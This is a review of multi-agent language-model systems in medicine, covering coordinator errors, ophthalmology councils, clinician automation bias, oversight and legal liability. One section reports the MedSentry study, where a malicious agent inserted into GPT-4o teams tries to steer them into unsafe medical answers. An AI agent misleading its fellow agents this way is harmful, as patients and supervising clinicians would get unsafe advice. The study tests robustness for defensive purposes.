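In two other cases, the coordinator settled a disagreement without looking at the evidence. In one, a radiology agent correctly saw enlarged ventricles on a scan, but the coordinator kept the answer of two agents that had read them as normal. In the other, two specialist agents chose answer A for a pelvic CT scan, but the coordinator chose B because the agent labelled as the radiologist preferred it. That label was a poor guide, because every agent in a run used the same language model and so had the same training in radiology.

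Agents can also agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. In one case, three specialist agents chose the same option on a question about cancer staging but applied different rules to the lymph nodes. The coordinator described the conflict as a difference in terminology.

Review sometimes worked. One question concerned a study of inserting breathing tubes in a helicopter, in which two tubes had gone into the oesophagus. A reviewing agent pointed out that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss those two errors, and this changed the course of the discussion. Unlike most reviewers, this agent returned to the evidence and added something new.

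Some teams were more accurate than the same language model working alone, but many were less accurate when that model was strong. No agent in the study estimated a patient's risk, searched a health record or called a tool, so the failure rates may be different in a prediction system. The experiment by Hou and colleagues is closer to that setting, and there too the team with one large model in every role ranked patients slightly less accurately than the model alone.

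### Ophthalmology councils that reduced harm

Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) had more success with teams of different models in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*. They tested three "councils" of four models on 100 synthetic cases of eye disease, which five ophthalmologists had created for an earlier study. The first council had flagship commercial models from Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, the second had faster models from the same companies, and the third had open-source models.

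Each of the four models first gave a diagnosis and a plan without seeing the other answers. All four then reviewed and ranked the answers, including their own, with the names removed. Finally, one model acting as chair read the original case, the four answers and the reviews, and wrote the council's answer.

Claude Opus 4.6 compared every answer with the ophthalmologists' reference and judged whether following the answer could harm the patient. The safest member in the table is the one with the lowest rate of potential harm.

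| Council | Correct diagnosis: average member | Correct diagnosis: council | Potential harm: average member | Potential harm: safest member | Potential harm: council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship commercial | 90.8% | 95% | 22.5% | 7% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 10% |
| Fast commercial | 86.5% | 96% | 31.8% | 9% (GPT-5.2) | 16% |
| Open-source | 83.2% | 91% | 38.5% | 28% (Kimi K2) | 22% |

Every council beat its average member on both measures, but two of the three had a higher rate of potential harm than their safest member, and a hospital can choose the best model instead of an average one. The gap between GPT-5.2 Pro and its council is only three cases and could be due to chance. The gap for GPT-5.2 is harder to attribute to chance, because its council gave harmful advice in eight cases where GPT-5.2 alone did not, and the reverse happened in only one. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in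 the same council, gave harmful advice in 39 cases where the council did not, and the reverse never happened.

The councils reduced harm from dangerous advice more than harm from missing advice. Based on the published figures, harmful answers that involved an error of commission fell from about 17% of all answers with single models to 6% with councils, while answers that were harmful only because of omissions fell from about 14% to 10%. Omission alone therefore accounted for a larger share of the councils' harmful answers, 60.4% compared with 44.5% for single models. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that a council may discard a relevant point if only one model raises it.

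These rates depend on the grader. The flagship council's rate of potential harm was 10% with the first grader and 19% with a second, OpenAI's o4-mini, and the two graders agreed only moderately about which answers were harmful. The overall pattern was the same with both, including the advantage of GPT-5.2 over its council. The cases were also tidier than those of real patients, since each was a complete written description that pointed to one diagnosis.

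### Does it matter how the agents are connected?

An error can spread only if other agents read it, so how a team's agents are connected might limit the damage. Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MedSentry* with teams of five GPT-4o agents. They gave each team medical requests designed to draw out unsafe answers, then replaced one agent with a malicious one that tried to mislead the others. An evaluator agent scored the safety of the output from 0 to 90, using the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The scores below cover the first 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of each answer.

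| Pattern | How agents share their work | Score without the malicious agent | Score with it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Agents exchange messages without a leader | 81.8 | 79.7 | 2.6% |
| Layers | Each layer passes its work to the next, and the last one summarises | 78.3 | 75.8 | 3.2% |
| Centralised | Agents report to a leader, which gives the verdict | 76.2 | 71.6 | 6.0% |
| Shared pool | All agents read and add to a common record | 75.8 | 69.2 | 8.7% |

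More discussion made some teams worse. When the number of rounds rose from one to three, the drop in the centralised team grew from 6.0% to 17.2%, while the drop in the decentralised team stayed at 2% to 3%. Larger teams generally resisted the malicious agent better. In the shared pool, the drop shrank from 13.2% with three agents to 8.8% with six. This may be partly because one malicious agent makes up a third of the smaller team but only a sixth of the larger one.

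The ranking of the four patterns is less certain than it appears in the table, because the evaluator scored different kinds of output. It scored the leader's verdict in the centralised team, the final summary in the layered team, and the whole discussion in the other two.

A deliberately malicious agent also differs from one that makes an honest mistake. The malicious agent argued for its position, whereas a wrong troponin value may just sit in a summary until another agent uses it. Honest mistakes can be more dangerous when agents share them. Four of the five agents in this experiment were sound, but if all five run on the same model, all five may misread the same note, and changing how they are connected would then not help much.

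The shared-pool result is still a useful warning for hospitals because a health record works in much the same way. If one agent wrongly writes "troponin normal" into the record, every agent that later opens it can read the error, including agents from other companies with no direct connection to the first.

### Why some teams help and others don't

The most obvious difference between the two main studies is that the teams in MedAgentAudit used one model for every role, while each ophthalmology council combined four. The studies also differed in their cases, discussion rules and grading, so the comparison can't prove that model diversity caused the difference in results. NOHARM gives more direct support for diversity, since mixed teams scored higher there than models that reviewed their own work. Misaghi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which mixed teams diagnosed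 rare diseases and complex cases better than teams of models from a single company. Mixing models is therefore sensible, but a hospital would have to measure how often its models fail on the same patients to know how much protection this gives.

Access to the original data also matters. The chair of each ophthalmology council received the full case and the four answers from models that had read it separately. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that extra agents don't help a system that can't reach the records it needs. Agents also have to use the data they can reach. In the misread-label case, the image was part of the question, but the agents based their discussion on the first description of it. An agent reviewing the case of the man with chest pain should therefore look for the troponin result in the record before it sees the first agent's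 score.

The benefit also depends on how good the single model is. In both studies, weak models benefited most from working in a team, while strong models could perform worse. Misaghi and colleagues suspect that discussion with less capable models diluted GPT-5.2's good answers. To support a claim that a team "improves safety", a study therefore needs to compare the team with its best member rather than its average one.

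Finally, the arithmetic for two checkers assumed that a single objection is enough to stop an error. If the majority can overrule the objection, much of that protection disappears. In the ophthalmology councils, the chair had instructions to favour the higher-ranked answers and not to mention the council. This kept the grading fair, but a doctor who received such an answer would not know if one model in four had recommended something else.

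For example, suppose three agents review each draft. Each misses 10% of errors and wrongly objects to 10% of correct drafts, and their mistakes are independent. These figures are invented:

| Rule for sending a draft to a doctor | Errors that get through | Correct drafts sent to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| At least two agents object | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| At least one agent objects | 0.1% | 27.1% |

If the agents shared blind spots, more errors would get through under either rule. The stricter rule sends more than a quarter of correct drafts to a doctor. That would be too many for routine appointment letters, but the extra review may be justified before discharging a patient with chest pain.

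## Can a supervising clinician catch the errors?

A team of agents can send doubtful drafts to a doctor, but this protects patients only if the doctor notices the errors. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice, and many accepted it. In other experiments, doctors failed to follow good advice. Most of this evidence comes from simulated cases, and none of it involves agents that act on a risk estimate.

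### What review requires

Suppose a doctor has to approve the discharge of a man with chest pain, whose missing troponin result the agent read as normal. To catch the error, she first has to see the inputs. "HEART score 2, low risk" gives her nothing to question, but "troponin: 0 points, no result found" shows her the mistake. She also needs time. If the agent drafts 120 actions in a shift and a proper check takes three minutes, checking them all takes six hours. She has to know enough to disagree, in this case, that a heart attack is possible even with a normal electrocardiogram. Finally, she must be able to stop the discharge before it takes effect, which she can't do if the system acts while she is with another patient.

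The share of errors that reviewers catch has a direct effect on safety:

errors that get through = errors in the drafts × (1 − share that reviewers catch)

These figures for 1,000 drafts are invented:

| System | Drafts with an error | Share that reviewers catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, careful reviewers | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| Original system, hurried reviewers | 50 | 50% | 25 |
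| Better system, trusting reviewers | 20 | 40% | 12 |

The better system makes less than half as many errors as the original, but slightly more errors get past its reviewers, because they no longer check as closely as the original system's reviewers did. Wu and colleagues warn that accurate models can have this effect.

A doctor can have a high catch rate and still be a poor reviewer. A doctor who rejects all 1,000 of the original system's drafts catches all 50 errors but also discards 950 good drafts. Even a doctor who rejects only 10% of the good drafts discards 95 of them, and some of the patients affected may wait longer for care they need.

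### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested it with 27 radiologists, who graded mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each radiologist also saw a grade suggested by AI, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct grades from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

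Experience therefore gave some protection, but not enough to rely on. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* comes closer to clinical prediction, because the doctors saw risk estimates written by a language model. More advanced training greatly reduced the odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), but only 20 trainee doctors took part, and they read descriptions of breast scans instead of the scans themselves.

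Bad advice can also mislead doctors who think it comes from a person. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI.

A study by Biro and colleagues (2025) is closer to how an agent would hand over its work. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors did not address the errors adequately, yet 75% of participants considered the drafts safe. If this means that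 25% to 35% of doctors caught each error, 33 to 38 of the 50 errors in the invented example would get through. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but this catch rate is much lower than the 80% a hospital might hope for.

### Doctors who had been trained to expect mistakes

Hospitals often propose training as a remedy. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a registered randomised trial of physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The 44 participants had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

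*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average diagnostic reasoning score of 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

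These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to look at ChatGPT's advice, so the effect on those who read it may have been larger.

Training did not prevent automation bias in the trial. But the trial had no group of untrained physicians and no group without AI, so it can't show whether training reduced the bias or whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice would have. It also used written cases, so it can't show what happens when a doctor can examine the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based assistant that made suggestions during the conversation,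 and it too reports signs of overreliance.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a newer trial, tested a two-part nudge meant to make physicians more alert. The 72 physicians, all trained in AI, diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three. The first part of the nudge reminded them how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. The second showed a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

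Physicians who saw both cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the size of the loss in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The newer trial can't show which cue helped. The traffic light could be green for a wrong answer if all three models made the same mistake.

### When the doctor would have been wrong anyway

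Some errors get past a reviewer who would have made the same mistake without help. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed the same lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. The pathologists' final diagnoses in those 120 readings were:

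| Final diagnosis | Readings |
|---|---|
| Correct, despite the wrong AI output | 26 |
| Same as the AI, and also wrong without AI | 81 |
| Same as the AI, but right without AI | 12 |
| Wrong in some other way | 1 |

The pathologists caught only 22% of the AI's errors, but automation bias explains only a minority of the failures. In 81 of the 93 readings that matched the AI's wrong output, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. These samples were probably difficult for both the pathologists and the AI.

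The 12 changed diagnoses are a tiny share of 5,264 mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. In the 120 readings where it was wrong, the pathologists could have been right without AI in at most 39 (26 + 12 + 1), so the wrong output changed a correct diagnosis in at least 12 of 39, or about 31%. However, 477 readings that had been wrong without AI were correct with it, so a hospital that removed the AI to avoid automation bias would probably have more wrong diagnoses.

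*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the revised estimate crossed a 25% threshold to the AI's side. The switch was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38 (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure did not make wrong switches more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The finding on error size is based on descriptive figures because too few data remained for the planned analysis.

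### Leaving out good advice

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a system that is right. In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to a language model improved physicians' diagnoses. According to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

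The physician trial in NOHARM, the benchmark of specialist consultations, found that AI advice helped, but again less than it could have. Wu and colleagues recruited 101 American generalist physicians, who each wrote management plans for six cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with a chat assistant built on GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including other AI tools. The order varied, and each physician served as their own comparison. The researchers scored all 606 plans with the benchmark's weighted F1 measure.

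Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that did not, but the assisted physicians still scored below the leading language models working alone. In the chat logs, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physician then left out of the plan, which helps explain the gap. If the physicians had added everything the assistant recommended, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' own plans or the assistant's advice, because each included things the other had missed.

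Only 72 of the 101 physicians sent the assistant a message, and those who did averaged 1.8 messages per case. Sending more messages was not associated with better plans. Physicians who used AI outscored those who did not, and this gap was wider than the gap between the assigned groups. However, it is weaker evidence, because the physicians who chose to use AI may have differed in skill or had easier cases.

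The higher scores don't show that any patient would have recovered faster, because the physicians wrote plans for reconstructed cases. The trial also included no planted errors, so it can't show how many dangerous suggestions the physicians would have caught. Since most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, reviewers need to check a draft for missing items as well as incorrect ones.

Evidence from real consultations is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in routine care, tested whether physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could hardly tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not (F1 score 0.57, P = 0.81). The researchers take this as compelling evidence against direct copying, but the notes would also look alike if physicians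 had ignored the chatbot, or if it had suggested what they would have written anyway.

### From doing the work to monitoring it

A clinician supervising an agent has to review a series of actions instead of a single answer. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. The participants hoped that agents would take over paperwork and coordination. But one nurse said, "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts," and the participants expected to spend time checking what the agents had done.

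Mache and colleagues call this extra checking "second-order workload". It includes looking for errors, correcting them and stepping in on unusual cases. One nurse worried that she would never be finished, because the agent would keep working after her own tasks were done. Participants also expected to remain responsible for whatever the agent did. Several feared that people would stop questioning a system that usually worked. In the invented example, the trusting reviewers missed 60% of the errors for this reason.

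These are expectations rather than measurements. The participants volunteered, and the interviewer defined agentic AI for them before asking about it. But a study of real messages suggests that checking can use up the time that automation saves. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (Dartmouth, 2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (Shryock, 2026) reports that AI-drafted replies often created more editing work than they saved. The researchers measured how closely the drafts matched what physicians would write, which is only an indirect measure of time.

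One response is "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which the agent works alone and passes only difficult cases to a person. Wu and colleagues expect health systems to move toward this approach, partly because clinicians are scarce and can't keep up with a large volume of recommendations. Staff who already face dozens of sepsis alerts for each true case would have good reason to welcome it.

*After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) objects that an agent that decides which cases to refer to a doctor has to recognise its own limits. It compares the supervisor to a school principal who learns of trouble only when a student turns up at the office. The article is an opinion piece, but simple arithmetic supports the concern. Suppose the agent refers 60% of the drafts that contain errors, and doctors catch 80% of the errors they see. Doctors then catch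 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, of all errors, and 26 of every 50 get through. An agent that read a missing troponin result as normal would have no reason to refer the case.

### Do clinicians lose the skill to disagree?

Doctors who rarely do a task themselves may become worse at spotting a system's mistakes. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the screen during the examination. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so other changes may explain some or all of the fall.

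*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

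| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first. But three of the inexperienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations in that phase, and the results don't rule out a modest loss of skill. The two studies don't settle whether doctors lose skill at colonoscopy after using AI, and neither tested whether doctors get worse at judging risk after working with a prediction agent.

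### Which forms of oversight are more than nominal?

The best evidence from real patients comes from breast screening. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. The trial supports having specialists with access to the original images use AI for one well-defined task. It provides less evidence about a doctor who has to approve a chain of decisions from a summary.

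For that doctor, the nudge trial gives some support to case-specific warnings, especially from a source other than the system that wrote the draft. Making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer is also sensible, and Sánchez includes it in his description of well-calibrated reliance. But he presents this as a framework, not a finding, and in *Stuck on Suggestions* making a first estimate did not stop experts from switching to a wrong answer.

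Explanations are a weaker safeguard than they seem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that showing the reasons for an AI's output does not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in a wrong answer. A fluent paragraph on why a patient is at low risk may only make a mistake more convincing. A list of the AI's inputs is easier to verify because the doctor can compare it with the record. If it includes "No troponin result found", for example, she can check whether the record contains one.

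Oversight is nominal when a clinician signs a finished draft without seeing its inputs, has only seconds to read it, or can object only after the action has taken effect. Training does not make up for these conditions. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) proposes that software should make disagreement easy and require clinicians to document their confirmation before a recommendation enters the record. Both proposals are reasonable, but clinicians can click through a required confirmation without checking the recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so a catch rate from one hospital may not apply to another. A hospital can estimate its own rate by planting known errors among practice drafts, as Biro and colleagues did, and counting the errors staff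 catch and the good drafts they reject.

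## Who is responsible when a patient is harmed?

Suppose the man with chest pain goes home because an agent read his missing troponin result as normal, and a heart attack that night permanently damages his heart. A company built the agent, a hospital connected it to its records, and a doctor approved the discharge without noticing the error. A court may have to decide which of them pays. The doctor's licensing board may ask whether she did her job properly, and the man's family may disagree with both the court and the board about who was to blame.

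### Moral responsibility, professional duty and legal liability

Moral responsibility for a harm means deserving blame for it. People usually deserve blame only if they could have prevented the harm and knew, or should have known, that it might happen. Professional duty is the standard of work and conduct that a profession requires of its members. Legal liability is an obligation to compensate the injured person.

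| | Moral responsibility | Professional duty | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does anyone deserve blame? | Did the clinician meet the profession's standards? | Who must compensate the patient? |
| Who decides | No official body | A licensing board or regulator | A court, or the parties in a settlement |
| Typical result | Blame, an apology, a promise to change | A warning, retraining or loss of a licence | Payment |

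Professional responsibility and legal liability don't always coincide. A doctor who approves 50 discharges without reading them has failed in her professional duty, but if every patient recovers, none of them has an injury to sue over. A company may owe compensation for a defect that was nobody's fault.

Professional rules for clinical AI are still at an early stage. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* reports that the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, convened a group in October 2026 to begin work on recommendations. California has also passed a law that requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI. Placing this duty on the facility makes sense because a doctor can't exercise much judgment if the hospital gives her too little time for each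 patient.

### Why agents make responsibility harder to assign

Several organisations usually contribute to what one agent does. One company may supply the language model, another may build the agent around it, and the hospital may connect it to a laboratory system from a third. The combination can fail even when each part works as its maker intended.

An agent may also take a harmful step that nobody chose. If an ordinary program gives a missing troponin result 0 points, a programmer wrote that rule, and a lawyer can ask the programmer why. A language model can fill in the 0 without any such rule, and may do so for one patient but not the next.

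Xie and colleagues write that when agents exchange intermediate results, even the developers may be unable to reconstruct how an error arose. Running the agents again on the same record may not reproduce the error, because language models can give different answers to identical inputs and the company may have updated the model since.

When agentic AI harms a patient, blame is hard to justify because people may not have been able to foresee the step that caused the harm. Doctors also find it harder to do their duty, since they can't check inputs they never see. A patient who has to prove the cause of an injury may lose in court if no record shows it. Xie and colleagues also cite research on teams of humans and AI in which people tended to take responsibility for failures, while the system as a whole got the credit for successes.

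### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the moral problem in a 2004 paper, *The responsibility gap*. People usually hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because the manufacturer or operator can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that this reason does not hold for machines that learn, because they can change their own rules while they run. If nobody has enough control over the machine's behaviour, it seems unfair to blame anyone for the harm it does.

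This argument only partly applies to hospital agents. Most don't retrain themselves while in use, because a company fixes the underlying language model before release. But an agent chooses its own sequence of tool calls, so its developer may be unable to predict what it will do with a particular patient.

Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people hold one another responsible in several ways, and that these practices are flexible enough to cope with new technology. For example, a family can ask a company to explain an error, apologise and keep it from happening again, even if the company could not have foreseen it.

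Responsibility can also lie in an earlier choice. Someone who lets an aggressive dog run loose can't predict whom it will bite, but is still to blame for the bite. Similarly, a hospital that lets an agent discharge patients knows that the agent will sometimes make mistakes, even if the hospital can't predict which ones. This reply works well for the missing troponin result, because reading missing data as normal is a well-known error, but less well for a failure that no reasonable test would have revealed.

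John Danaher accepts that such gaps exist but argues that some are welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he suggests that machines could relieve people of some of the moral burden of choices in which every option is bad. That might apply to deciding who gets the last intensive care bed, but not to the man with chest pain, because waiting for his troponin result would have been a good option.

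### The liability sink

Another worry is that one person will take too much of the blame. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Tom Lawton and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual arrangement reduces the doctor to a "sense check" on the AI's recommendation but leaves her legally accountable for the decision. She then bears liability for a recommendation that she could neither fully understand nor control.

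Madeleine Clare Elish described a similar pattern in other industries in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the human operator can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its makers.

The responsibility gap and the liability sink can occur in the same case. Even if nobody clearly deserves blame for an agent's error, the doctor may seem the obvious person to sue because her approval is in the record.

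The financial part of the argument is weaker where an employer pays. In England, an NHS hospital trust is normally liable for the negligence of its staff, so the doctor rarely pays compensation herself. She can still face an investigation, damage to her reputation and the distress of having approved the discharge.

Protecting doctors from liability could also make patients less safe. Many doctors in the experiments on automation bias accepted faulty advice, and the threat of a lawsuit gives doctors a reason to check such advice more carefully. But the threat can't help a doctor who lacks the time or information to find the error. It would therefore be fairer to base a doctor's liability on whether she had a realistic chance to catch the error.

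### How negligence works

Negligence is a legal claim that someone's carelessness caused an injury. The patient generally has to prove four things: that the defendant owed a duty of care, that they failed to meet the required standard, that this failure caused the injury, and that the injury led to losses the law compensates. Doctors clearly owe their patients a duty of care, but it is less clear what duty an agent's developer owes to a patient it has never met.

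Courts usually compare a doctor with competent colleagues. For other defendants, some American judges also use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance that harm will occur without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an agent could prompt a doctor whenever a troponin result is missing, at a cost of $3 in staff time, and that without the prompt one in 5,000 of these patients suffers an avoidable injury worth $400,000. P × L is then $80, which is more than $3, so leaving out the prompt would be careless. These figures are invented, and courts treat the formula as a guide rather than a required calculation.

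Under the formula, whether a safeguard is worth its cost also depends on its details. If the prompt appeared for every patient and only one in 50 had a missing result, the expected saving would fall to $1.60 per prompt, less than the $3 cost.

Causation is often the hardest part of a claim about a missed diagnosis, because the patient was already ill. The man with chest pain has to show that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the damage to his heart. If earlier treatment never makes the injury more likely, the chance that it would have saved an injured patient is:

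(risk with late treatment − risk with early treatment) / risk with late treatment

If 60% of similar patients suffer lasting damage with late treatment and 20% with early treatment, the probability that the delay caused a harmed patient's damage is 40/60, or 67%. This is enough to prove causation in England, where the patient has to show only that the delay more likely than not caused the damage. If early treatment lowers the risk only from 60% to 40%, the probability is 33%, and the claim would normally fail even if everyone agreed that the discharge was careless. Some American states allow partial compensation for a lost chance of recovery.

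### How product liability works

Product liability lets an injured patient claim against the maker of a defective product. Under strict liability, the patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless.

American product liability law distinguishes between manufacturing errors, unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. Design and warnings matter most for software, because every copy is normally the same. For design defects, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have made the product safer. This test is close to negligence, since the court again weighs the risk against the cost of avoiding it.

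An opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review argues that existing legal doctrines are enough and that AI does not need its own courts. Under its proposal, malpractice law would cover the clinician's decisions, and product liability would cover defective design, poor warnings and undisclosed updates. The doctrine of corporate negligence would make hospitals liable for unsafe deployment, weak training and failure to monitor. The division is sensible, but it helps only patients who can find out which of these things went wrong.

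### The United States

American healthcare providers currently carry most of the legal risk. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI, considers providers the liable party in most states if something goes wrong while they are using an AI tool.

A contract can help protect a software company from liability when a patient is harmed. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, decided by the Alabama Supreme Court in 2023, a patient had died after screening with a tool that looked for heart abnormalities. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

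This reasoning could also protect the developer of an agent that drafts a discharge for a doctor to approve. It fits poorly with an agent that completes the discharge itself, because no doctor makes the final decision. A similar problem could arise under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, which generally allows a drug company to warn the doctor instead of the patient. The doctrine assumes a doctor stands between the product and the patient and can use the warning. A decision by Alabama's court also does not bind courts in other states.

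Bettelheim also quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who studies the role of algorithms in society. Hilbert sees courts around the country concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do, but his comment is about AI in general and doesn't show how a court would treat a hospital agent. According to KFF, some Democrats in the Congress that begins in January 2027 plan legislation to clarify when technology companies are liable for harmful AI outputs.

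### The United Kingdom

British doctors worry about being held liable whether or not they follow an AI's advice. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) summarises a June 2026 paper by Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing claims and complaints. A doctor who rejects good advice from an AI could face a negligence claim, but one who follows bad advice could become the "liability sink" for the AI's error. Medical Protection wants the law to change, and is also concerned about triage algorithms and tools that write clinical notes.

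English courts judge a doctor's actions by whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept them and whether that opinion has a logical basis. This test gives some protection to a doctor who rejects an AI's advice for good clinical reasons. It is harder to apply to new technology, because doctors have not yet agreed on how thoroughly to check an agent's draft.

Medical Protection also points to a gap in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the main product liability law. Courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Act, so a patient harmed by a standalone AI program can't use it to claim against the developer. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, took a similar view in a draft statement earlier in 2026, but added that the Act would apply to AI built into a physical product such as a smart fridge. A patient harmed by the same faulty software might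 therefore have a strict liability claim if it came inside a heart monitor, but only a negligence claim if the hospital downloaded it.

Phillips notes that the law is not entirely settled and that the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, plans to review product liability. The Taskforce also sees an advantage in negligence, because a court can consider who owed a duty in the particular case and what standard to apply. But this flexibility has a drawback for the patient, who has to prove that someone in a complicated chain of suppliers was careless.

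### The European Union

Patients in the EU will soon have a stronger claim against developers. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 product liability law and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. The patient doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim about complicated technology:

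1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the discharge letter and the troponin result that arrived later.
2. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets and keep the request proportionate.
3. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The same presumption applies if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury.
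4. If the agent was defective and the injury is typical of that kind of defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
5. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the patient may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but doing so is harder without useful records, which gives developers a reason to keep them.

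Two other rules reduce the chance that a doctor becomes a liability sink. A developer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured patient, so a licence like the one in the Alabama case would not by itself defeat the patient's claim. The developer also owes the patient the same amount even if a doctor's mistake contributed to the harm, although it may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital.

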